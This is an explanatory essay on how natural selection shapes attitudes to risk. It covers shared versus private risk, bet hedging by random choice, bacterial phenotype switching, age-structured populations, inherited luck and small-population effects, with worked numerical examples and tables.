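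Suppose a type faces the coin toss for two or four in every generation, and the toss is private half the time and shared half the time. The alternative is a guaranteed average of 2.9. If the type's members cannot tell the two kinds of toss apart and all choose alike, the type does best by always gambling, and it grows by a factor of √(3 × 2.83), or about 2.91, per generation. Dividing its members between the two options could raise this to about 2.93 at most. A type that gambles only when the toss is private grows by a factor of √(3 × 2.9), or about 2.95. After a hundred generations, it has grown about three and a half times as much as the type that always gambles. Selection therefore favors telling the risks apart if there are reliable signs and noticing them takes few resources. Otherwise it favors a compromise, which may be too cautious for private risks and not cautious enough for shared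 ones.

### Average size and typical size

An obvious objection to favoring the private gamble in the dominance example is that the shared gamble brings more offspring on average, 3.1 rather than 3. Because the tosses are independent across generations, the expected size of the type that takes the shared gamble multiplies by 3.1 in every generation, while the private gamblers' expected size only triples. If selection favors the more numerous type, the type with the larger expected size should win.

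Both calculations are correct, but they describe different things. The expected size is an average over all possible histories (sequences of heads and tails), and a few lucky ones can dominate it, as in the example from Lewontin and Cohen. A typical history has about as many heads as tails. The next table compares the two measures for types that start at the same size.

| Generations | Expected size, shared gamblers relative to private | Size with equal heads and tails, private gamblers relative to shared | Chance that the shared gamblers are ahead |
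|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 38% |
| 100 | 27 | 9 | 24% |
| 1,000 | about 170 trillion | about 4 billion | 2% |

After a thousand generations, the shared gamblers have by far the larger expected size, but they are almost certainly behind, because they need at least 534 heads in a thousand tosses to be ahead.

The typical history matters for selection because a type takes over in one actual history. The growth formula describes an outcome whose probability approaches one as the generations pass. If we average over histories instead, the natural quantity to average is the type's share of the population, since taking over means approaching a share of 100 percent. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so a few extraordinary histories cannot dominate the average. After a thousand generations, the shared gamblers make up about 2 percent of the population on average across histories, and this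 average continues to fall toward zero.

The objection does have force when a type lives in several places with independent luck. Suppose the shared gamblers live on two islands, each with its own coin, and their offspring spread evenly over both before the next toss. In half of all generations, one island gets heads and the other tails, and the type multiplies by 3.1. It multiplies by 4.1 in a quarter of generations and by 2.1 in the remaining quarter. Its long-run growth factor is now about 3.02, slightly above the private gamblers' 3, so selection now favors the dominating gamble.

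With more islands, the factor approaches the mean, 3.1. A drought that affects everyone in one valley is therefore a shared risk for a type confined to that valley, but close to a private risk for a type spread over many valleys, provided the valleys have independent weather and individuals move between them often enough. The formula also assumes that everyone reproduces at the same time, in separate generations, and some models with continuous births do not penalize shared risk.

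## Why can selection favor choosing at random?

Selection can favor choosing at random because members of a type then make different choices, so they don't all depend on the same weather. If two options do well in different years, a type that splits its members between them may grow faster than it would with either option alone. Biologists call this bet hedging, which means reducing how much a type's growth varies across generations, usually with fewer offspring on average.

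### A coin toss that beats both options

Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and everyone has to choose an action before knowing which kind of year it will be. Action A brings four offspring in a wet year and one in a dry year, and action B does the reverse. A type that always chooses A multiplies by 4 in half of all years and by 1 in the other half, so its long-run growth factor is √(4 × 1) = 2. A type that always chooses B has the same growth factor.

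Members of another type each toss their own coin, choosing A on heads and B on tails. If the type is large, about half its members choose each action. In every year, wet or dry, half the members have four offspring and half have one, so the type multiplies by 2.5. Suppose it starts at the same size as a type that always chooses A. With equal numbers of wet and dry years, it outnumbers that type by about nine to one after ten generations and by about five billion to one after a hundred.

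Each individual has to toss its own coin. If one toss decided for the whole type, either everyone would again have four offspring or everyone would have one, and the growth factor would fall back to 2.

The individual gains nothing by tossing a coin. She has an equal chance of having four offspring or one whether she chooses A, chooses B, or tosses. The toss only makes her outcome independent of the outcomes of others of her type.

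This preference for tossing a coin violates the independence axiom. In expected utility theory, the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so tossing a coin between two equally good options is exactly as good as choosing either one. Here A and B are equally good for growth, but the mixture is better than both. The violation concerns actions whose results depend on the weather, and it may disappear if utility depends on relative fitness, which is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population average.

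### How often to choose each action

An even split is no longer best if 70 percent of years are wet. Let *f* be the probability with which each member chooses A, which is also the share of a large type that does so. The type's growth factor is 4*f* + (1 − *f*) = 1 + 3*f* in a wet year and *f* + 4(1 − *f*) = 4 − 3*f* in a dry one. Its long-run growth rate is therefore

0.7 ln(1 + 3*f*) + 0.3 ln(4 − 3*f*).

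Raising *f* helps in wet years and hurts in dry ones. At the best share the two effects balance, so that

0.7 × 3/(1 + 3*f*) = 0.3 × 3/(4 − 3*f*),

which gives *f* = 5/6. The type then multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.5 in dry ones, for a long-run factor of 3.5<sup>0.7</sup> × 1.5<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2.71. Always choosing A gives 4<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 2.64. The difference looks small, but after a hundred typical generations it amounts to about seventeen to one.

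A is strictly better than B, which has a growth factor of only about 1.52. The favored rule chooses A five times in six and B otherwise. Independence requires that always choosing A be better than this mixture, but the mixture grows faster.

If wet years have probability *p*, the same steps give a best share of (5*p* − 1)/3, as long as this is between zero and one. The table compares this share with always choosing A and with probability matching, which means choosing each action as often as it is the right one.

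| Wet years | Best share choosing A | Growth factor at best share | Always A | Probability matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 67% | 2.55 | 2.30 | 2.54 |
| 70% | 83% | 2.71 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| 80% | 100% | 3.03 | 3.03 | 2.92 |
| 90% | 100% | 3.48 | 3.48 | 3.33 |

Once 80 percent of years are wet, the type should stop randomizing. Brennan and Lo give a general test, which uses the ratio of the offspring of someone who chooses B to the offspring of someone who chooses A, averaged over all years. If the average is below 1, always choosing A is best. With 90 percent wet years, the average is 0.9 × ¼ + 0.1 × 4, or about 0.63, so every member should choose A. With 70 percent, it is about 1.38, so some members should choose B. Swapping A and B in the test shows when always choosing B is best. If both averages are above 1, the type should randomize.

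Probability matching is exactly right when the wrong action leaves no offspring at all. Suppose the right action brings *m* offspring. In wet years only the members who chose A reproduce, and in dry years only those who chose B. The long-run growth rate becomes

*p* ln(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *f*)) = ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

The best share satisfies *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *p*. The number *m* drops out, so the type should match the probabilities however many offspring success brings. In the earlier sun-and-rain example from Zhang and colleagues, a type that splits 80 to 20, like the weather, grows by a factor of about 1.82 per generation.

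Matching is also nearly right when the wrong action is merely very bad. If it brings 0.1 offspring on average instead of one, and 70 percent of years are wet, the best share of A is 71 percent. When a mistake loses fewer offspring, the type needs to hedge less against it, and the best share moves further from the probability. Brennan and Lo suggest that this could explain why animals match probabilities in some experiments and not in others. People also match in the laboratory, though perhaps for other reasons.

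Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, simulated animals that nest either in a valley, which floods when it rains, or on a plateau, where the sun kills the young. The sun shines 75 percent of the time, and a good site brings three offspring. The type that always nested in the valley grew from 10 members to almost 16 million in thirteen generations, while the matching type, which chose the valley 75 percent of the time, reached about 31,000. Then it rained, and the valley type died out. After 25 generations the matching type had about 174 million members, and a type that chose the valley 90 percent of the time had about 7 million. The types seem to have had separate weather, since the 90 percent type shrank sharply in a generation when the valley type tripled. Their exact sizes therefore aren't fairly comparable, but the long-run ranking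 agrees with the formula.

All of these results depend on shared weather. If each individual in the first example had her own weather, with a 70 percent chance of a wet year, a type that always chose A would multiply by 3.1 per generation, while a type that chose A five times in six would multiply by only 2.9.

They also assume that nobody can predict the weather. Brennan and Lo define intelligence as any correlation between an individual's choice and what turns out to be successful, and show that a positive correlation raises the growth rate if achieving it does not reduce reproduction too much. The benefit also depends on whether individuals make the same mistakes. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common in the first example. If each individual makes her own forecast and is right 60 percent of the time, independently of the others, the type grows by a factor of 2.8 per generation.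 If everyone follows a single forecast that is equally accurate, the factor is only 2.30. The type would grow faster if its members ignored that shared forecast and each tossed a coin. With only the shared forecast available, it would grow fastest, by a factor of 2.55, if each member followed the forecast with probability two thirds.

### What the offspring inherit

If each individual inherits her choice, a mixed population of A-choosers and B-choosers grows more slowly over time than a population of coin-tossers. Suppose half of a population always chooses A, half always chooses B, and wet and dry years are equally common. In the first year the population multiplies by 2.5, as the coin-tossers do. But if that year was wet, A-choosers now make up 80 percent of the population, and a dry year multiplies it by only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6. Over the two years the population quadruples, while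 the coin-tossers multiply by 6.25.

In 1982, William Cooper, who later derived Savage's axioms from evolution, and R. H. Kaplan proposed "adaptive coin-flipping", in which offspring inherit a probability of developing each trait and chance determines which one they develop. In *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping* (2013), Cooper explains the idea with rabbits that need white coats in snowy winters and dark coats in snowless ones. A population of one color triples in its good years and stays the same size in its bad ones, so over five good years and five bad ones it grows 243-fold. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each year, so it grows 1,024-fold over the same ten years.

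Cooper compares the rabbits to an investor who splits her money between two countries. To keep the split even, she has to move money every year from the country that did better to the one that did worse. The rabbits can't do this if coat color is inherited, since the white ones leave more white offspring after a snowy winter. But if every rabbit has a 50 percent chance of growing up white, whatever the color of its parents, the population returns to an even split each year. A random event during development could determine coat color, and an irrelevant cue that the animal responds to by instinct could determine a behavior.

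Selection can also favor uneven odds. Suppose dark rabbits merely double in snowless winters. An all-dark population then grows 32-fold in ten years and an all-white one 243-fold, but the best mixture, with a quarter of the rabbits dark, grows 298-fold. Mixing can also help when the options often do well or badly in the same years. In another of Cooper's examples, some birds migrate and others stay at home, and in 60 percent of years conditions are equally good or equally bad for both. An even split grows 432-fold, and either fixed choice 243-fold. Splitting helps less here than in the original rabbit example because in most years it offers no protection.

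### A spread of fixed attitudes to risk

A type can divide itself between two options without individuals randomizing each choice, if its members differ in how much risk they will accept. Heller and Nehama model a choice between a safe option and a gamble whose outcome is the same for everyone who takes it. They show that a type with such varied members can do almost as well as one whose members randomize.

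Suppose the safe option brings two offspring and the gamble brings one or five with equal probability. If all members of a type choose alike, they do best by gambling, with a growth factor of √5, or about 2.24. If two thirds gamble and one third play safe, the type multiplies by 4 in good generations and by 4/3 in bad ones, which gives a growth factor of about 2.31.

A suitable spread of preferences produces almost exactly this division. Heller and Nehama use expected-utility maximizers with constant relative risk aversion, whose attitude to a gamble stays the same if all the numbers of offspring are multiplied by the same factor. Their utility for *y* offspring is *y*<sup>1−ρ</sup>/(1 − ρ), or ln *y* if ρ = 1, where a higher ρ means more caution. An individual with ρ = 0 values a gamble at its arithmetic mean, one with ρ = 1 at its geometric mean, and one with ρ = 2 at its harmonic mean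 (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). For the gamble on one or five offspring, these means are 3, 2.24 and 1.67.

Anyone with a coefficient below about 1.35 therefore prefers the gamble to a guaranteed two offspring. If the coefficients are spread evenly between 0 and 2, about 67 percent of the type will gamble, which is very close to the best share. The match extends to other gambles. Heller and Nehama prove that the whole type should play safe if the safe option is at least as good as the gamble's arithmetic mean, and should gamble if the safe option is no better than the harmonic mean. Between these limits the type should divide, so its most cautious members should value gambles at the harmonic mean and its least cautious at the arithmetic mean.

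They tested the even spread in a simulation with 10.7 million randomly generated choices. A type in which everyone was risk-neutral fell 7.7 percent short of the best possible growth factor. The shortfall was 2.1 percent for a type in which everyone had logarithmic utility, the best uniform rule, and 0.14 percent for the type with the even spread. The results were similar when they drew the gambles in other ways.

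Expected-utility maximization cannot close the remaining 0.14 percent gap, because the exactly optimal population has preferences that violate the independence axiom, which expected utility requires. In that population, the individual with the median level of caution prefers three offspring for certain to a gamble that brings 1.5 with probability ¾ and 20 with probability ¼. But if each option is mixed half and half with an even chance of 10 or 15, she prefers the mixture that contains the gamble. Heller and Nehama conjecture that such complicated preferences would require more mental resources than the extra 0.14 percent is worth, but they do not model this burden.

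Fixed attitudes avoid the problem of rebalancing because offspring do not inherit their parents' level of caution. All members of the type have the same genes, which produce different attitudes in different individuals, so the mix of attitudes is the same in every generation. Chance sets each individual's attitude once, as she develops, whereas a coin-flipper leaves every choice to chance and might accept a gamble today but refuse the same one tomorrow. Someone with a fixed attitude would choose the same way both times, and if she were more cautious than her relatives about one gamble, she would be more cautious about others too. She could satisfy every axiom of expected utility even though the choices of her type as a whole do not fit any single utility function.

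There is some evidence of such a spread in people. Heller and Nehama cite Halek and Eisenhauer (2001), who estimated from life-insurance data that about 80 percent of people have coefficients between 0 and 2. But those coefficients describe attitudes to money, and they would match attitudes to offspring only if the number of offspring were proportional to money.

Differences in risk attitudes don't solve the wet-and-dry problem. If 70 percent of years are wet, A gives an individual a 70 percent chance of four offspring, while B gives only a 30 percent chance. Both give one offspring otherwise. Anyone who wants more offspring and considers only her own chances will therefore choose A, whatever her attitude to risk. For one sixth of the type's members to choose B, there must be some other source of variation, such as a coin toss. Heller and Nehama's results cover only one risky option per generation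 and leave the general case open.

### Bacteria that switch at random

Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009), in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, tested whether random switching can evolve in the laboratory. They grew twelve populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* for sixteen rounds, alternating between still and shaken broth. Each round lasted until some cells formed colonies that looked different from the founding cell's. The researchers then discarded the old type, however common it was, and started the next round from a single colony of a new type, so a lineage could survive only by changing its appearance repeatedly.

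At first the bacteria did so through a new mutation in each round. But in two of the twelve populations, a type evolved whose cells switched at random between having and lacking a thick outer capsule, which produced two kinds of colony. Both switching types lasted through the remaining seven rounds. None of the control populations, in which the researchers always kept the original appearance, produced a switching type.

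The researchers sequenced the genome of one switching type and found nine mutations, the last in a gene called *carB*. Putting this mutation into the type's immediate ancestor made the ancestor switch, and reversing it stopped the switching. The earlier mutations mattered too. The *carB* mutation also caused switching in the original strain but did not help that strain grow. When the researchers repeated one round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 populations started from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 started from the original strain.

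To test whether switching kept the type alive, Beaumont and colleagues repeated the selection but did not count the type's two kinds of colony as new. Other types then replaced it every time. Its initial rise needs a different explanation, because the *carB* mutation also made the bacteria grow faster than their immediate ancestor in still broth. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hedging can preserve a switching type than that hedging made it common.

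The experiment also differs from the wet-and-dry example because the experimenters always removed whichever type had been common, whereas weather doesn't respond to what a population does. Starting each round from a single colony also protected the switching type from faster-growing rivals that would otherwise have eliminated it. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, compare this regime to an immune system that learns to recognize the most common form of an invader. They acknowledge that the experiment alone did not prove that these two features caused switching to evolve, though later simulations by Libby and Rainey supported the idea.

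The experiment did not measure whether the bacteria switched at the best rate. Persister cells provide better evidence of this. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population of *E. coli* randomly stops growing. These persister cells can survive a dose of antibiotics that kills the others, and then restart the population. Rainey and colleagues cite work showing that the best rate of switching between growing and dormant states depends on how often the environment changes. They consider this a compelling reason to regard persistence as an adaptation.

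### Selection on groups or on types?

Brennan and Lo suggest that the success of randomizing types can be read as "a primitive form of group selection". Group selection usually means that a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it is a disadvantage within each group. With 70 percent wet years, a member who chooses B because of her coin flip can expect 1.9 offspring instead of 3.1 with A, so she can seem to be making a sacrifice for her group.

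But as in the earlier example of the dominated gamble, ordinary selection between types already explains the result. Suppose a mutant that always chooses A appears among individuals who choose it five times in six. In wet years its descendants multiply by 4 and the others by 3.5, while in dry years its descendants multiply by 1 and the others by 1.5. The descendants' share of the population grows in most years, but it falls by more in the dry ones and eventually shrinks toward zero. This happens even if the two types never form separate groups.

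Zhang and colleagues see no need for a separate process, but they think selection under shared risk may be common enough to deserve its own name. They define a group as all individuals with the same characteristics, whether or not they live together.

Cooper prefers to call coin-flipping a form of altruism that does not depend on kinship, reciprocity or group selection. Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, instead treats the individual as the maximizer, and Brennan and Lo note that he uses a different measure of fitness. The word altruism fits better when following the favored rule lowers an individual's expected number of offspring, calculated before she tosses her coin. The rule lowers it by 0.2 when 70 percent of years are wet, but does not lower it when wet and dry years are equally common.

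## How much depends on how the population reproduces?

The extra penalty on shared risk depends heavily on how the population reproduces. The results so far assume separate generations, in which everyone breeds once and then dies. If individuals instead breed continuously from birth, shared ups and downs in birth and death rates do no more harm than private ones. The penalty usually returns if the young have to grow up before they can breed, or if disasters kill many individuals at once. If offspring inherit their parents' luck, selection can even favor some long shots.

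### Breeding without generations

Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, studied a population in which births and deaths occur all the time. In the simplest version, they do not depend on age. Such a population grows like money under continuously compounded interest, so at a constant rate *r* it multiplies by *e*<sup>*rt*</sup> in *t* years. If shared weather holds the rate at *r*₁ for *T*₁ years and at *r*₂ for *T*₂ years, the population multiplies by

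*e*<sup>*r*₁*T*₁</sup> × *e*<sup>*r*₂*T*₂</sup> = *e*<sup>*r*₁*T*₁ + *r*₂*T*₂</sup>.

The exponents add, so the long-run growth rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by the time spent at each. Private luck leads to the same average if newborns draw their own luck, because a fixed share of a large population then grows at each rate.

Suppose that individuals have an average of one offspring a year in good weather and 0.2 in bad weather, that newborns can breed at once, and that nobody dies. A good year multiplies the population by *e*, or 2.72, and a bad year by *e*<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.22. If good and bad years are equally common, the population grows in the long run by a factor of √(2.72 × 1.22), or 1.82, per year. With private luck, the growth rate is always 0.6, which gives the same yearly factor, since *e*<sup>0.6</sup> is also 1.82. Variation between years still reduces long-run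 growth, because the average of the two yearly factors is 1.97. But in this model that loss is exactly offset because everyone born in a shared good year starts breeding at the high rate.

This doesn't contradict Robson's result for separate generations. Robson and Samuelson point out that the same gamble can look harmful or neutral, depending on the safe alternative. If a shared coin toss decides between four offspring and two, the long-run growth factor is 2.83. The gamble looks harmful compared with a safe factor of 3, the average of 4 and 2, but neutral compared with a safe growth rate equal to the average of ln 4 and ln 2.

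The favored attitude to gambles over food therefore depends on what the food affects. If food affects the birth rate at each moment, and newborns can breed at once, the type that selection favors treats shared and private gambles alike. This type maximizes expected utility, with the birth rate as its utility function, so it can still be cautious about food if each extra unit raises the birth rate by less than the last.

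### Sudden disasters

Robatto and Szentes distinguish these environmental variations from natural disasters, which reduce the population instantly. In an interview with the Wisconsin School of Business, Robatto gives changes in food and water supply as examples of environmental variations, and earthquakes and floods as examples of natural disasters.

As with the earlier catastrophes, deaths that come all at once lower the growth rate more than independent deaths do. If disasters strike an average of *d* times a year and each spares a fraction *S* of the population, they lower the growth rate by *d* ln(1/*S*).

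Disasters also lead to violations of expected utility, because a type's growth depends on the logarithm of the fraction of the whole type that survives. Suppose floods strike a valley and landslides strike the hills. Each happens once in forty years on average and kills 90 percent of the individuals who live there. A type that lives only in the valley loses 5.8 percentage points of growth a year. If its members instead each toss a coin to decide where to live, and toss again after every disaster, 55 percent of the type survives each disaster. Disasters then strike the type twice as often, but it loses only 3.0 points a year. The coin toss is better than either of two equally good options, which again violates the independence axiom.

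The full criterion in Robatto and Szentes's model is the sum of an ordinary expected utility, which accounts for environmental variations, and a term for disasters. The disaster term is not an expected utility, and it makes the favored type less tolerant of shared risk.

### Growing up before breeding

Newborn humans cannot breed at once, and Robson and Samuelson show that this generally restores the difference between shared and private risk. They use the Euler–Lotka equation, which determines a population's growth rate λ from its birth and death rates at each age:

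1 = ∫ *e*<sup>−λ*a*</sup> *p*(*a*) μ(*a*) d*a*.

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability of surviving to age *a*, and μ(*a*) is the birth rate at that age. The factor *e*<sup>−λ*a*</sup> reduces the weight of later births, because in a growing population a later birth adds to a larger total. Private risk affects only the average birth and death rates in the equation. If shared conditions change rarely, the population has time to settle into the growth rate for each set of conditions, and its long-run growth rate is approximately the average of these rates.

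The simplest case is a species that breeds only at age 20 and has μ offspring. The equation becomes 1 = *e*<sup>−20λ</sup>μ, so λ = (ln μ)/20. Because growth again depends on the logarithm of μ, shared risk carries the same penalty as in the model of separate generations. The population grows 5.2 percent a year when all its members share a coin toss for four offspring or two, and 5.5 percent when each has its own toss.

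In a more realistic case, individuals start to breed at age 15 and continue at a constant rate. The next table gives the growth rate for each of three birth rates. Robson and Robalino take the middle one, 0.15 daughters a year, from a study of the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people in Paraguay. A constant death rate would lower all the growth rates by the same amount.

| Births per year | Growth rate if breeding starts at birth | Growth rate if breeding starts at 15 |
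|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 3.1% |
| 0.15 | 15% | 6.1% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 7.8% |

Suppose shared conditions alternate between long periods with 0.05 births a year and equally long periods with 0.25. If breeding starts at birth, the population grows by an average of 15 percent a year, the same as with a steady 0.15 births. If breeding starts at age 15, average growth is about 5.5 percent, below the 6.1 percent from a steady 0.15. The fifteen-year wait reduces how much each birth adds to growth, and it does so more when the population is growing faster, so additional births raise growth less in good times than in bad.

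Shared risk isn't always harmful in a population with age structure. Robson and Samuelson found conditions under which rare shared changes in fertility raise long-run growth when they occur at young ages but lower it when they occur at old ages. Additional births at either age speed up growth, and faster growth gives more weight to early births and less to late ones. Rare shared changes in death rates raise long-run growth whether they occur at young or old ages.

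When they let resources determine both fertility and survival, they found that selection favors seeking shared risks to income when young and avoiding them when old. They suggest that people might therefore be expected to move out of the stock market as they age. But in this model, the switch from seeking to avoiding shared risks can come very early in life. For small changes in fertility at a single age, the Euler–Lotka equation implies that shared risk stops raising growth and starts lowering it at age (*T*² + σ²)/(2*T*), where *T* is the average age of mothers at a birth and σ is the standard deviation of that age. In a population of constant size with *T* = 27 and σ = 7, the switch comes at about age 14, so shared risk would lower growth at the ages when nearly all human births occur.

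In an online appendix, Robatto and Szentes also considered age structure and suggested that shared risk is still neutral in a certain sense. Robson and Robalino think theory alone cannot settle the question, and turn to experiments on whether people prefer private risks to comparable shared ones.

### When too little food means no offspring

Aversion to shared risk can become extreme if individuals need a minimum amount of food to breed. In *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds*, Robson and Samuelson (2022) studied a population of mixed ages in which each additional unit of food raises fertility by increasing amounts at first, then by decreasing amounts. In the simplest version, fertility is zero below a threshold. Selection can then favor arbitrarily high aversion to a shared risk, even if a sufficiently bad outcome is very unlikely.

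The reason is easiest to see when generations don't overlap. Suppose an animal has *r* − 4 offspring if it finds *r* units of food, and none if it finds 4 units or less. A gamble brings 10 units with probability 0.99 and 4 units with probability 0.01. If each animal's luck is independent, a type that takes the gamble averages 5.94 offspring per member and thrives. If all its members have the same luck, the type dies out at the first shortage, which comes after a hundred generations on average. Even a guaranteed 5.1 units, which brings only 1.1 offspring, would be better in the long run.

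With the earlier square-root fitness function, sharing the same risk would lower the growth factor only from 3.151 to 3.148, because 4 units of food would still bring two offspring. The extreme aversion arises only if reproduction fails for everyone at once while there is still some food. In a population of mixed ages, survivors can breed after a short famine, so the shortage has to be severe or long to do comparable damage.

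When the risk is private, a threshold can instead favor gambling, as it did for the earlier animal that needed 10 units to breed.

### Inherited luck

So far, each newborn's luck has been either independent of everyone else's or shared by everyone. Heller and Robson (2020), in *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving*, consider luck that passes from parent to offspring. For example, a hunter's new technique might turn out well, and her children might copy it. Her luck is then independent of her neighbors' luck but not of her descendants'.

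In the earlier example, a coin toss decides whether an individual has four offspring or two. Suppose now that each founder of a large type tosses once and all her descendants keep the result. Half the families then quadruple in every generation and half double. After ten generations, the families that quadruple make up 99.9 percent of the type, and the type is almost nine times as large as it would be if every individual tossed separately. Its growth factor per generation approaches 4, compared with 3 when individuals toss separately and 2.83 when each generation shares a single toss.

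Luck doesn't have to last forever to have this effect. If each newborn has a 10 percent chance of a fresh toss and otherwise keeps her parent's result, the growth factor is 3.81. With a 50 percent chance, it is 3.28. Heller and Robson conclude that correlation between parents and offspring raises growth, while correlation between members of the same generation lowers it.

Their own model uses continuous time without age structure, where shared and private risk are otherwise equivalent. An individual redraws her birth rate at an average of λ times a year, with probability *q*<sub>*k*</sub> of obtaining the rate *x*<sub>*k*</sub>. Without deaths, the long-run growth rate *x*\* is the solution of

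*x*\* = λ Σ *q*<sub>*k*</sub>*x*<sub>*k*</sub>/(λ + *x*\* − *x*<sub>*k*</sub>)

that is above the highest birth rate minus λ. This solution is always above the average birth rate. It approaches the average when redraws are very frequent, and the highest rate when they are very rare, however unlikely that highest rate was.

The formula leads to a taste for skewed gambles, meaning gambles with a small chance of a very large prize. Suppose the yearly birth rate in percent is the square root of the food an individual gets, and that she redraws once in 25 years on average. Three options all bring 2.5 units of food on average:

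| Option | Growth rate if luck is not inherited | Growth rate if luck is inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 units for certain | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| Even chance of 1 or 4 units | 1.50% | 1.56% |
| 10% chance of 25 units, otherwise nothing | 0.50% | 2.00% |

If luck is inherited, selection favors the certain option over the even gamble, but favors the long shot over both. Winners of the long shot have so many descendants that 40 percent of the population ends up with the high birth rate, although only a tenth of draws produce it. Heller and Robson suggest that this could explain why people who generally avoid risk still buy lottery tickets. For this explanation to work, a large enough prize must once have been able to raise birth rates far above normal, and its effect must often have lasted into the next generation. The taste for long shots must also have survived into a time when income may no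 longer raise the birth rate.

When inheritance is partial, natural selection no longer favors expected-utility maximization. In the example, the long shot is as good as a certain birth rate of 2 percent. If each is mixed half and half with a birth rate of 4 percent, the independence axiom of expected utility requires the two mixtures to be equally good. But the population grows at 3.24 percent under the mixture with the certain 2 percent and at 3.08 percent under the mixture with the long shot. They differ because the population grows faster under the mixtures, and a temporary run of high births is a smaller advantage in a faster-growing population.

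These results assume infinitely many families. Heller and Robson also simulated populations that began with 3,000 individuals in 300 dynasties. All members of a dynasty had the same birth rate, either 0 or 2 percent a year, and redrew it together. The death rate was 1.4 percent. In the typical runs they describe, the outcome depended on how often individuals moved between dynasties. When moves were rare compared with redraws, one or two successful dynasties came to hold most of the population. Drawing a zero birth rate was then almost a shared risk for the whole population, which eventually died out. When individuals moved at least a quarter as often as dynasties redrew, the population grew slowly, as the theory predicted.

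### Small populations

In a small population, even independent luck does not average out, so selection can favor caution about the number of offspring itself. For example, in a population that always has two animals, one might always obtain a payoff of 10 while the other, the gambler, obtains 5 or 15 with equal probability. Both have the same average payoff. If each newborn's chance of being the gambler's offspring equals the gambler's share of the total payoff, that chance is 5/15 after bad luck and 15/25 after good luck, which averages about 47 percent. The average is below 50 percent because a high payoff for the gambler also raises the total by which that payoff is divided.

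The biologist John Gillespie described this effect in the 1970s. In a population of *N* individuals, a type with mean offspring μ and variance σ² does about as well as one that always has μ − σ²/*N* offspring. A gamble that brings zero or two offspring with equal probability has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Its variance is equivalent to reducing the mean by about 1 percent in a population of 100, and by 0.01 percent in a population of 10,000.

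Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics*, simulated competition between a cautious type that always received 10 and a gambling type that received 5 or 15. Each type started as half the population and had offspring in proportion to its payoffs. The cautious type took over in 53 to 56 percent of runs, with no significant difference between populations of 10 and 1,000. Gillespie's penalty is smaller in a larger population, but so are the random changes that can overwhelm it, so the odds stay about the same. When individuals made many such choices in a lifetime, their luck averaged out and the advantage of caution faded. Even in the case most favorable to caution, the gamblers took over in more than 40 percent of runs, so a particular species' attitude to risk may depend a lot on chance.

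In other simulations, where new attitudes could arise by mutation, population size did matter. Each individual inherited a value χ and gambled once in its life, with probability χ of winning a payoff of 1/χ. Every gamble had an average payoff of 1, and a higher χ meant more caution. In populations of 100, the average χ rose to about 0.69, compared with 0.5 if selection had favored no value of χ. A preference for caution evolved only in populations of fewer than about 1,000, or in larger populations divided into groups of 150 or fewer. Mutation may explain the difference from Kolodny and Stern's result, since it keeps bringing back reckless types and the weak selection in a large population cannot remove them. The result for groups also depends on how groups compete. In these simulations each group kept a fixed size, so individuals competed only within their own group, even when many migrated.

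The link between payoffs and offspring can matter more than population size. Kolodny and Stern note that in some species, only individuals in good enough condition breed, as with female vipers and albatrosses, while in others, such as red deer, a few males father most of the young. Suppose a large population is half cautious individuals, who always obtain 10, and half gamblers, who obtain 5 or 15. If only the top fifth breed, all the parents are gamblers who won, and the cautious type disappears in one generation. If only the bottom fifth fail to breed, they are all gamblers who lost, and the gamblers' share falls from 50 to 37.5 percent. Kolodny and Stern simulated several such schemes and concluded that no simple rule about risk preference holds for all of them.

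### Noisy choices

Selection can also favor an apparent taste for risk because that taste corrects errors in choosing. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, simulated competition between fifteen types, each combining one of three attitudes to risk with one of five ways of perceiving probabilities. In each generation, individuals chose between two gambles with random rewards and probabilities. They were more likely to choose the gamble with the higher subjective value when its advantage was larger, but they didn't always choose it. Each type then reproduced in proportion to the rewards its choices brought.

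Wu and Pulcu ran the competition for a hundred generations in each of 10,000 environments. When choices were fairly precise, the type that came to dominate was risk-neutral and perceived probabilities correctly. When choices were very noisy, a risk-seeking type that perceived probabilities correctly did best. Wu and Pulcu then let 1,000 types with randomly drawn characteristics compete in each environment. Most winners were risk-seeking, and the precision of choices no longer much affected which type won.

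They attribute the success of the risk-seeking types to fewer mistakes. If utility is the reward raised to the power 1.5, for instance, guaranteed rewards of 9 and 4 have utilities of 27 and 8. The difference grows from 5 to 19, so a noisy chooser is less likely to take the smaller reward. At a noise level where a risk-neutral individual picks the larger reward 62 percent of the time, the risk-seeking individual picks it 87 percent of the time. The distorted utilities of the winning types therefore made up for errors in choice, much as the inborn taste for food in Samuelson and Swinkels's model made up for errors in individuals' estimates. Because the simulation counted each choice at its expected reward, it did not test whether selection favors variation in the number of offspring.

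The table compares what the different assumptions imply. The last column shows whether the favored type maximizes expected utility over its own offspring (or over its own birth rate, where individuals breed continuously).

| Assumption | Favored attitude | Does expected utility survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate generations, private luck, large population | Neutral to risk in offspring | Yes |
| Separate generations, shared luck | Averse to shared risk | No |
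| Continuous breeding from birth, shared changes in birth and death rates | The same for shared and private risk | Yes |
| Sudden shared disasters | Less tolerant of shared risk | No |
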